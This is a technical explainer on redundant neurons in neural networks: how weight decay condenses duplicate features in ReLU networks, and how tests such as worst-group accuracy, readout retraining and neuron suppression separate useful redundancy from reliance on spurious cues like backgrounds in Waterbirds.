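A neuron's amplitude is steady when q = −λ/2 and shrinks towards zero at angles where q is closer to zero. If no training point activates a neuron, its q is zero, and its amplitude falls to 4 per cent of its starting value by epoch 16,000 and to about one ten-millionth by epoch 80,000. Its direction never changes, so we should leave such neurons out when we compare input weights.

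We can use the same balance to calculate the errors that hold the two main groups in place. If only those groups remain, the prediction is too low by 0.0032 at x = 1 and too high by 0.0038 at x = 1/3, with the same errors on the left. Condensation has produced copies of a slightly wrong feature in the right-hand group, which settles at an angle of −17.4 degrees instead of the target's −18.4 degrees.

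The balance also explains why the last stage is so slow. Near a minimum with a depth of λ/2, the angle between two neurons shrinks at a rate of about λ. At this learning rate, the angle halves every 6,900 epochs, so it would shrink by a factor of about 600 between epochs 16,000 and 80,000. With half the weight decay, the neurons would take twice as long to reach the same alignment.

Xu and colleagues also ran two comparisons without weight decay. With the same large starting weights, the network fitted the points quickly but never condensed. With small starting weights (an exponent of 1), it fitted them more slowly and formed two dominant groups, although some weak neurons stayed scattered. Either weight decay or small initialisation can therefore produce condensation.

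### The transformer runs and the limits of the theorems

Xu and colleagues then trained two small transformers that differed only in weight decay, with a coefficient of 0 in one and 0.8 in the other. Each input contained a number followed by two of four instructions (add 5, add 1, subtract 2 or subtract 8), and the model had to apply both. Training included 14 of the 16 ordered pairs and left out the two that combine "subtract 2" with "subtract 8".

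They compared the 64 rows of the weight matrices that produce the queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much an attention head uses each token. With weight decay, the matrices shrank, and by epoch 300 their rows had aligned in groups. The model with weight decay was also much more accurate on the missing pairs. The runs started from identical weights and used the same data, so the difference in decay probably caused both effects. But a single pair of runs can't show that the alignment improved the accuracy. The two-layer theory also doesn't directly apply to these rows, because they aren't ReLU neurons.

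The theorems cover only two-layer ReLU networks that take one number as input and are trained on squared error, with continuous training instead of separate updates. The theorem about rapid fitting describes a limit in which m^(1−2γ) becomes very large, but this quantity is only 2.9 in the 200-neuron experiment. The theorem about stronger errors applies only to the early part of compression.

The condensation theorem assumes that a group of neurons is already near a slowly moving minimum, that each neuron's output weight equals the length of its input weight vector, and that neurons at nearby angles all respond to the same training points. It shows that such a group will tighten, but not that ordinary training will create one. In the four-point example, the final minimum is about one degree from the angle at which a neuron stops responding to x = 1/3, so the theorem would cover only neurons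 already within about a degree of the minimum.

Cross-entropy loss and batch normalisation, both common in image classifiers, complicate the comparison further. With cross-entropy, which Doimo and colleagues used for their convolutional networks, the errors keep shrinking but never reach exactly zero, even without weight decay. Batch normalisation makes a neuron's output almost independent of the size of its input weights, so shrinking them doesn't weaken the feature as it does in the theory.

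### When duplicates last and when they fade

Condensation explains why neurons align, but a network could still end up using only one neuron in each direction. Weight decay alone doesn't favour one neuron over many. Its penalty on a neuron is (λ/2)(a² + r²), which is λA when a and r are equal. The total penalty is therefore the same for one neuron with amplitude A as for thirty copies with amplitude A/30 each. The advantage calculated earlier for spreading the toy layer's readout weights over many copies assumed fixed activations. It disappears for exact copies if their input weights can shrink too.

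Once the copies share an angle and have balanced weights, the amplitude equation multiplies all their amplitudes by the same factor. The ratios between the amplitudes therefore stay constant, so all the copies remain.

Unequal scales can change this. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) trained eight ReLU neurons to imitate a single one. All eight started with the same direction and contributed equally to the network's output. When their input and output weights also had matching scales, all eight learned the feature and kept equal shares.

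In the other version, one neuron started with an output weight of about 5.7 and input weights of length 0.022, and the other seven started with these two values swapped. Each neuron's initial contribution was the same as in the first version, because the product of the two values was unchanged. But the speed of turning depends on their ratio, a/r, so for the same errors the first neuron turned about 65,000 times as fast as the others. It learned the feature and removed the error before the other seven had turned much, and their output weights then faded to zero. Both versions ended up computing the same function.

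Several of the earlier tests would give misleading results for the seven faded neurons. These neurons keep large input weights and have identical activations, so correlations and component counts would show extensive redundancy. But the direction they share is the one they started with, not the feature the network learned. Deleting all seven would not change the output, which comes almost entirely from the eighth neuron.

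Weight decay shrinks the difference between a² and r², which moves the neurons towards the condition in which duplicates share a feature, but it may act too late. With λ = 0.001, halving the difference takes about 350 units of training time, while the fast neuron in this example needs only a small fraction of one unit to learn. Ordinary initialisation draws all of a layer's weights from the same distributions, so neurons with many inputs start with similar scales, and extreme imbalances like Wang's are unlikely to arise by chance.

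Wang's proof requires normally distributed inputs, a single target feature and a starting direction within 60 degrees of that feature. In experiments with two target features, changing the scales again changed which neurons learned each feature, in all 20 random starts. But when both favoured neurons began closer to the same feature, other neurons sometimes kept part of the other feature.

### Duplicates that average out noise

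Duplicate neurons become useful when each makes a different small error. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, using a teacher-student experiment. A fixed network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a wider network, the student, learns from those labels. They added noise to the labels and used each example only once.

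In one run, the teacher had two hidden neurons with an S-shaped activation function, and the student had five. Two student neurons learned the weights of the first teacher neuron, and three learned those of the second. The output weights within each group added up to roughly the output weight of the matching teacher neuron, so the student averaged several noisy estimates of each teacher neuron. Goldt and colleagues call this the denoising solution. For a teacher with one hidden neuron and a small learning rate, the student's squared error falls in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of student neurons. Independent noise in the toy layer averages out at the same rate.

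The student has to be able to adjust its output weights. When Goldt and colleagues fixed them all at 1, two copies of the same teacher neuron would have counted it twice. The surplus neurons picked up label noise instead, and the error for small learning rates was proportional to

(K − M) + M/√3

where M is the number of teacher neurons. With M = 2, increasing K from 2 to 5 makes the error 3.6 times as large. Extra width can therefore help or harm the same kind of network, depending on which layers we train.

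Whether training produces redundancy also depends on the activation function. In ReLU networks with both layers trained, the error stayed constant as the student grew. Each ReLU student neuron partly matched the teacher neurons, rather than clearly copying one of them as in networks with S-shaped activations. Large students with S-shaped activations could also get stuck for long periods with their neurons unevenly divided among the teacher neurons. A random subset of neurons from such a layer could easily miss a feature that has only a few copies.

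Doimo and colleagues cite the denoising solution as theoretical support for clones. The two are similar but arose under different conditions. The student developed duplicate neurons without weight decay, and it never interpolated a fixed training set because every example was new and noisy. So neither weight decay nor interpolation is necessary for duplicate neurons in general, even if both mattered in the image classifiers.

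### Does redundancy depend on weight decay?

The studies that seem to disagree changed different settings and measured different things:

| Study | Regularisation | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doimo and colleagues | Weight decay on or off, two CIFAR10 classifiers | Residual correlations and error of random subsets | Clones only with weight decay |
| Casper and colleagues | Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation, AlexNet | Growth with width in component counts and tolerance of deletion | Modest effects |
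| Nanda and colleagues | Dropout and a covariance penalty, ResNet50 | Accuracy of new probes on random subsets | Little change |
| Xu and colleagues (weight decay) | Weight decay on or off, two-layer ReLU network with large starting weights | Angles of input weights | Condensation only with weight decay |
| Goldt and colleagues | No weight decay, two-layer S-shaped network | Match with the teacher's weights | Duplicates |

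Nanda et al. didn't vary weight decay, so the direct conflict is between Doimo et al. and Casper et al. A component count can miss a change in residual correlations, and an example shows how large that change can be.

Suppose each of sixty neurons carries the same signal, with variance 1, plus a small extra part with variance 0.04. In one layer, the extra parts are independent noise. In another, they are random mixtures of the same twenty weak signals. One principal component explains at least 96 per cent of the variance in both layers, so the count that Casper and colleagues used gives 59 redundant neurons in each. But if we predict the other neurons from ten chosen at random, the average residual correlation is 0.09 in the first layer and about 0.23 in the second, because the ten neurons capture nearly everything shared in the first layer but miss many of the weak signals in the second.

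Weight decay could therefore turn a layer like the second into one like the first without changing the component count. Both studies can be right, because wide networks may develop many nearly dependent neurons under almost any regularisation, while clones, which meet a stricter criterion, need more specific conditions. The strongest evidence that weight decay is one of those conditions still comes from the two CIFAR10 classifiers. The two-layer analysis suggests a plausible mechanism, but its proportional copies are simpler than clones with private noise.

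Weight decay isn't required in general, since small starting weights and noisy teacher-student training can each produce duplicates without it. To settle the disagreement for image classifiers, we would need to train the same architecture with several strengths of weight decay and several sizes of starting weights, continue well past zero training error, and apply both sets of measures to every network.

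### A checklist for the training record

Until someone runs that experiment, the training record can show whether a positive test is plausible and what else could explain it.

1. **Width.** Find the narrowest version of the network that fits the training set. In the CIFAR networks, Doimo and colleagues found that this width almost coincided with the size of a clone. A layer no wider than that has little room for clones. Check the earlier layers as well, because widening only the last one may not help.
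2. **Training error.** Record when the full network first reaches zero error, and whether random subsets reach it too. If the full network never does, clones would be surprising on present evidence, but weaker forms of redundancy would not.
3. **Weight decay.** Note the coefficient and which weights it applies to. For plain gradient descent, multiply the coefficient by the learning rate and the number of updates. In the four-point experiment this product was 0.04 after fitting, 1.6 after compression and 8 at the end. If it is far below 1, decay has had little time to shrink the weights, let alone align them. These values are only a rough guide for networks with batch normalisation or other optimisers.
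4. **Initialisation.** Compare each neuron's input weights before and after training. If the directions have barely changed, condensation can't explain the result. The untrained baseline can show whether the similarity was already there.
5. **Length of training.** Repeat the test on checkpoints saved after the training error reached zero, because redundancy may still have been rising when training stopped.

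## Telling redundancy from reliance on spurious correlations

Doimo and colleagues propose that in a wide network trained with weight decay, extra neurons copy useful features instead of fitting irrelevant ones. The subset and reconstruction tests give evidence of copying, but they can't establish that the copied features are useful, because thirty neurons that encode a misleading background can produce the same test results as thirty that encode the animal in front of it.

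### A layer that copies the wrong feature

Suppose a network classifies photographs of birds as waterbirds (+1) or landbirds (−1), and both are equally common. The background is a spurious cue, +1 for water and −1 for land, that matches the label in 95% of the training photographs. The other 5% show waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Thirty neurons in the last hidden layer each output the cue plus independent noise with variance 0.1. The readout averages their outputs and predicts "waterbird" if the average is positive.

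A single neuron misreads the background in about 8 out of 10,000 photographs, and the average of five neurons almost never does. Any subset of five or more neurons therefore scores 95 per cent on new photographs from the same source, but 0 per cent on the exceptions among them. Reconstruction doesn't use the label, so it works as well here as it did for the copies of s in the toy layer.

Doimo and colleagues also require a clone to fit the training set. This layer doesn't, because its training error stays at 5 per cent. But a wide network can remove that error by memorising the exceptions, as in the cow-and-camel data of Bayat and colleagues, and still fail on new exceptions.

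Even a small tolerance for training error can hide failures on the exceptions. Waterbirds, a benchmark much like this example, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds on land, the smallest group. A subset of neurons with a training error of 0.5 per cent would get about 24 photographs wrong. If all of them were waterbirds on land, it would fail on 43 per cent of that group. Nanda and colleagues also found uneven losses across categories, though less severe ones, when they kept only some of the neurons.

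Averaging more copies can even make the failure worse. The table repeats the example with noisier neurons, each with a noise variance of 1.

| Copies of the cue | Accuracy on all new photographs | Accuracy where cue and label match | Accuracy on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 93.0% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 16 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

A single noisy neuron sometimes misidentifies the background and so gets an exception right by accident, which sixteen neurons together hardly ever do. Test accuracy rises with the number of copies, just as it does when the copied feature is useful.

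### What removing neurons should do to exceptions

Suppose the network has also memorised its training exceptions. For one photograph of a waterbird on land, the thirty cue neurons together contribute −1 to the output. Other neurons, active only for this photograph, contribute +2, so the output is +1 and the prediction is correct. We then delete half the layer at random and keep the old readout. If half of the cue neurons survive, they contribute −0.5, and the prediction depends on how much of the +2 from the other neurons remains.

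| Neurons sharing the memory of one exception | Chance that the prediction stays correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 30 | 99.7% |

When neurons are deleted at random, photographs whose background matches the label stay correctly classified, because the remaining cue neurons still have the right sign. New exceptions stay misclassified, because the memory neurons don't respond to them. Random deletion should therefore lower accuracy only on training exceptions, and only if few neurons store each one. If many neurons store each exception, the training exceptions stay correctly classified too, and the layer's neurons may look like copies of each other. This prediction comes from a simple model, not from an experiment.

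The closest experiment is by You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, set a few of its feature maps to zero, and measured accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background. They chose the maps with the largest weights or the largest gradients (the loss's sensitivity to their weights), so this doesn't test random deletion. The table gives the size of the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the maps with the largest weights.

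| Maps removed | Landbirds on water, training | Landbirds on water, test | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 10.7 | 0.3 |

In the two groups where the background matches the bird, training accuracy changed by at most 1 point. You et al. conclude that a few neurons memorise the exceptions, and the results for waterbirds on land fit this well. The results for landbirds on water are less clear, since removing three maps changed test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy. There are also few photographs, so a 10.7-point change for waterbirds on land represents six of 56 images.

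You and colleagues also describe these neurons as the place where the network stores spurious features, but deleting the maps lowered accuracy on training exceptions. If the maps had carried the background cue, deleting them should have raised that accuracy, so they more likely held information needed to classify those photographs.

The network had not memorised most of the training examples it could have. Before any deletion, it correctly classified only 48 per cent of the training landbirds on water and 70 per cent of the waterbirds on land. You et al. also trained it without weight decay. The network therefore met neither of the conditions under which Doimo et al. found clones.

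You and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to produce similar features with and without its critical neurons. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 64.0 to 80.9 per cent. They take this as support for their account, but the gain fell from 16.9 points to 7.3 when cross-entropy replaced squared error as the loss function. The method also places more emphasis on difficult examples, which could help the exceptions whether or not a few neurons had memorised them.

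### Measuring accuracy in each group

To detect reliance on a cue, we need examples where the cue and the label disagree. The simplest test uses the ordinary test set:

1. Choose a suspected cue and record its value for every example.
2. Divide the examples into groups by label and cue. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups.
3. Measure accuracy in each group and report the lowest, the worst-group accuracy, alongside the average.
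4. Do the same for the training examples.

If accuracy on exceptions is high in training but low on new examples, the network has probably memorised the training exceptions. If accuracy is low on both, the network relies on the cue and has not memorised the exceptions. In the bird example, average accuracy is 95 per cent and worst-group accuracy is 0 per cent.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, used this test to study width. They trained ResNet10 networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is much rarer among men than among women. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on 1 to 10,000 random combinations of a fixed network's features, each passed through a ReLU. They weighted each example in inverse proportion to its group's share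 of the training data to counteract the imbalance.

As the models grew, average test error fell but worst-group error rose. On CelebA, worst-group test error was 25.6 per cent for the narrowest network and over 60 per cent for the widest networks, which fitted all their training examples. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6 per cent for the best model, which had 90 random features, and at least 42.4 per cent for models large enough to fit all their training examples. Without the weighting, worst-group error was high at every size, so width was not the sole cause.

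Sagawa and colleagues explain the trend by the number of examples a model has to memorise. Suppose the network in the bird example could also use the bird's shape, a core feature equal to the label plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. Shape indicates the wrong label in 16 photographs out of 100. A network that uses shape must memorise those 16 to reach zero training error, while one that uses the background must memorise only the five exceptions. Memorising an example takes extra weight, so a training procedure that favours small weights will favour the background. If half the photographs were exceptions, a network that uses the background would have to memorise 50, and using shape would require less memorisation.

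They proved a version of this for a linear model with many noise features. When the model uses the cue, the sum of its squared weights is at most a constant plus a term proportional to the number of exceptions. When it uses the core feature, the sum is at least proportional to the total number of training examples. The full theorem covers an extreme case, with at least 2,000 matching examples for every exception. But in simulations where 10 per cent of the examples were exceptions, worst-group error rose from 28.5 per cent in the best small model to about 55 per cent in large ones.

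The theory also explains why the weighting fails in large models. Once a linear model can fit every example, training without a weight penalty moves it towards the boundary farthest from the closest training examples. Counting some examples more heavily doesn't change that boundary.

Discarding data worked better. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, they kept only 3.4 per cent of CelebA, but a wide network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent and an average error of 11.1 per cent. On this smaller dataset, increasing width reduced both errors. Whether width helps a given architecture therefore depends on how common exceptions are in the training data. Stronger weight penalties also reduced worst-group error in wide networks, but raised average error somewhat. Since Sagawa and colleagues didn't measure redundancy, we can't tell whether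 the wide networks had many copies of the cue.

Worst-group accuracy covers only cues that somebody has labelled, and its estimates are noisy for small groups. If a group contains 56 photographs and the true accuracy is 70 per cent, the estimate will typically be off by about 6 points. A low score can also have causes other than reliance on a spurious cue. Experiments that change the background show that some groups are harder to classify.

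### Changing the cue while keeping the object

If we put the same bird on water and on land, any difference between the two predictions must come from the background. In the bird example, every prediction changes when the background does. A careful version of the test has four steps:

1. Cut the object out of each photograph and paste it onto several backgrounds of each type.
2. Count how often the prediction changes between types.
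3. Check the direction of the changes. A network that relies on the cue moves towards the label that usually accompanies the new background.
4. As a control, exchange one water background for another. If predictions change just as often, the cause may be the pasting or the unfamiliar scene.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50, 95 or 100 per cent of the time. They trained a fourth on birds against plain grey, which removed the background cue. All four started from ImageNet-pretrained weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new photographs.

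| Backgrounds during training | With land and water backgrounds | With grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Match in 50% of photographs | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Match in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Match in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any exceptions and did very badly when the background did not match the bird. Yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the other networks did. High accuracy without the cue therefore shows that a network has learned something about the object, but not that it ignores the cue when the cue is present.

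The network trained on grey backgrounds shows why we need the control. It couldn't learn the link between birds and backgrounds from Waterbirds, but its worst-group accuracy on real backgrounds was only 75.2 per cent, close to that of the network trained on images where birds and backgrounds matched 95 per cent of the time. Its errors may come from unfamiliar scenery or from a link already learned on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy alone can't distinguish these causes from reliance learned on Waterbirds.

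Blacking out a cue leaves an empty space, which can also act as a cue. Kirichenko and colleagues used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Blacking out the digit doesn't fairly test what the network learned about the bottom half, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat an empty space as a 1.

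For ordinary photographs, they used ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet categories into nine classes. They trained a new readout on features from a standard ResNet-50. Its accuracy was 92 per cent for objects on a black background and 86 per cent for objects on randomly chosen backgrounds. The random backgrounds carry no information about the object, so the 6-point drop suggests that they interfered with the prediction.

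Another test keeps the cue and exchanges the object. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures reliance as the covariance between the original label and the model's output when only the background is kept from the original image. For linear regression, it proves a trade-off between this covariance and test loss, so relying on a cue can improve accuracy on data from the training source. In the bird example, the background gives 95 per cent accuracy and shape alone gives 84, so an ordinary test set would favour the network that uses the background.

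### Retraining the readout on balanced data

A cue can dominate the predictions even when the layer encodes the object well. To find out whether the fault lies in the features or in the readout, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the features and replaced the readout:

1. Train the network in the usual way and freeze everything except the readout.
2. Take examples that the network hasn't trained on, keep all those in the smallest group, and draw equally many at random from each other group.
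3. Train a new readout on this balanced set, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights that sets many of them to zero.
4. Repeat with ten random balanced sets, average the ten readouts, and measure worst-group accuracy on the test set.

In the bird example, suppose thirty neurons copy the background and thirty others copy the bird's shape, all without private noise. If we fit the readout by least squares to data where the background matches the label 95 per cent of the time, the shape neurons get a total weight of 0.16 and the background neurons 0.76. If we refit it to balanced data, where the background doesn't predict the label, the shape neurons' weight rises to 0.5 and the background neurons' weight falls to 0. Accuracy on exceptions rises from almost 0 to 84 per cent, while accuracy on data with the original 95 per cent match falls from 95 to 84. Refitting the readout doesn't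 change the sixty neurons, so every redundancy measurement that uses only activations gives the same result for both readouts.

Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern on four benchmarks, two of images and two of text. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the cue is the presence of negations such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the cue is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

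| Dataset | Worst group, old readout | Worst group, new readout | Average, old readout | Average, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

A large gain means that the frozen layer contained a useful feature that the old readout had underused. Some of these features may come from pretraining rather than the biased data, because all four networks started from pretrained weights. But Kirichenko and colleagues also recovered useful features from networks trained from scratch on the images with two halves. The new readout recovered much less in the hardest of these tasks, where the digit always matched the label and the lower half showed a car or a truck. If retraining the readout doesn't help, the layer may never have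 learned the object properly.

The examples used to retrain the readout should be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues report clearly worse results when they reused training data. A likely reason is that the network had memorised the exceptions to the spurious correlation, so the new readout could separate them using features that work only for those examples, without using features of the object.

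Retraining the last layer doesn't always remove a spurious cue's influence. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied it to photographs of skin lesions, some of which also show coloured patches. The new readout discarded many neurons, but maps of where the remaining neurons responded still showed some influence from the patches. Some neurons responded to the lesion, some to the patch and some to both. A readout that uses the lesion signal from a mixed neuron also takes in the patch signal, unless it can use other neurons to cancel it.

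We could also use the balanced data to test what information a layer encodes redundantly. We would draw random subsets of neurons, as Nanda and colleagues did, and train two probes on each subset, one to predict the label and one to predict the background. If probes on small subsets can predict both, the layer encodes both redundantly; if they can predict only the background, only the background is encoded redundantly. The data need to be balanced because a label probe trained on the original data could get 95 per cent of the labels right from the background alone.

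### Removing neurons that respond to the cue

The most direct intervention is to find the neurons that carry the cue and delete them. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies a version of this to autoencoder features in the image-and-text model CLIP. The method compares each feature's average activation on training images with and without the cue, and sets the feature to zero if the difference exceeds a threshold.

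This comparison can select the wrong units if the data are biased. In the bird example, a neuron that copies the background differs by 2 between water and land. But 95 per cent of the photographs with water show waterbirds, so a neuron that copies the label differs by 1.8. A threshold of 1.5 would delete both neurons. If the four combinations of bird and background are equally common, the label neuron's difference is 0. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes suitable data for language models, with a biased set of male professors and female nurses and a balanced set containing all four combinations of gender and profession.

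Redundancy makes deletion harder to interpret. With the weights of 0.16 for shape and 0.76 for background, we have to delete 24 of the thirty background neurons before the network classifies a typical exception correctly. If we stopped after two or three, we might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't rely on the background. Deleting neurons at random from all sixty wouldn't reveal this reliance either, because on average it weakens both features by the same proportion. Once we find one background neuron, we can use correlations to search for its copies.

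If we retrain the readout after deleting the neurons that encode a spurious cue, missing a single copy can let the model rely on the cue again, because the new readout can give that copy all the weight. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, found something similar on CelebA when they suppressed the suspect neurons and retrained the readout on data balanced by label but not by cue. Worst-group accuracy was 87.3 per cent when they set the neurons to zero, but 71.5 per cent when they only reduced the activations to a fifth, no better than the 73.0 per cent without suppression. A readout can compensate for that reduction by multiplying its weights on those neurons by five.

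Zheng and colleagues identify suspect neurons without labelling the cue. For each class, they take a neuron's median activation on the examples the network gets wrong and subtract its median on those it gets right. If the difference is positive, they mark the neuron for removal. In the bird example, a neuron that responds to water is active for the landbirds that the network mistakes for waterbirds and inactive for most other landbirds.

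The method needs errors, so it should use held-out examples, because a network that has memorised the exceptions in its training data makes no errors on them. When Zheng and colleagues used training examples to find the neurons, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.0 per cent, compared with 92.2 per cent when they used held-out ones. The table shows how much suppressing the neurons improved results over retraining the readout alone.

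| Dataset | Worst group, retraining only | Worst group, retraining with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 83.1% |
| MultiNLI | 63.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 81.5% | 82.4% |

The three large gains are good evidence that the selected neurons helped the network make its biased predictions, but they don't prove that those neurons encode only the cue. Zheng and colleagues stress that real neurons mix useful and spurious features, and they select neurons by their association with errors, whatever caused those errors.

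These experiments also help distinguish cue neurons from memory neurons. Suppressing neurons that carry the cue should improve accuracy on exceptions, including new ones, as Zheng and colleagues found. Deleting neurons that hold memories should reduce accuracy on training exceptions but leave accuracy on new ones largely unchanged, as You and colleagues found in most of their comparisons.

*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) aims to reduce the worst group's loss by changing one weight. Such an edit can succeed even when many neurons carry the spurious cue, so its success doesn't show how many do. For example, if thirty neurons carry identical copies of the cue, each with a readout weight of 1/30, changing one of those weights to −29/30 cancels the other 29 and removes the cue from the output.

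It is uncertain how often networks copy a cue across many neurons. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that small networks trained on artificial yes-or-no tasks developed two groups of neurons, one that follows the cue and one that follows the core feature. In a four-layer network, neurons in each group took their input mainly from neurons of the same group in the layer below. Several neurons therefore carry the cue, which is necessary for it to be encoded redundantly. But neurons can depend on the same cue without being close copies, so we would still need the reconstruction test.

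### How the tests compare

The table compares the main tests under three conditions. "Measured" marks experimental results, and "inferred" marks predictions from the worked examples or from the logic of the test. In the last column, "measured" refers only to how much networks relied on a spurious cue, because the studies did not measure how many neurons encoded it.

| Test | Redundant useful feature | Memorised examples | Redundant spurious cue |
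|---|---|---|---|
| Component count | Measured: redundant neurons outgrow the layer in most networks (Casper and colleagues) | Measured: they can do so with random labels too (Casper and colleagues) | Inferred: many redundant neurons |
| Random subset, old readout | Measured: large enough subsets fit the training set (Doimo and colleagues) | Measured: training accuracy falls sooner as neurons are removed (Morcos and colleagues) | Inferred: correct where cue and label match, wrong on new exceptions |
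| Reconstruction from a subset | Measured: high R², uncorrelated residuals (Doimo and colleagues) | Inferred: depends on how many neurons share each memory | Inferred: same as for a useful feature |
| Accuracy in each group | Inferred: similar in all groups if they are equally hard | Measured: exceptions correct in training, often wrong when new (Sagawa and colleagues) | Measured: high average, low worst group (Kirichenko and colleagues) |
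| Changing the cue | Inferred: few predictions change | Inferred: memorised photographs may change, new ones give no consistent pattern | Measured: random backgrounds lower accuracy (Kirichenko and colleagues) |
| New readout, balanced new data | Inferred: little change | Inferred: no gain if the layer holds only memories | Measured: worst group improves if the layer also encodes the object (Kirichenko and colleagues) |
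| Deleting selected neurons | Inferred: deleting cue neurons changes little | Measured: training exceptions suffer, new ones mostly don't (You and colleagues) | Measured: worst group improves after suppression and retraining (Zheng and colleagues) |
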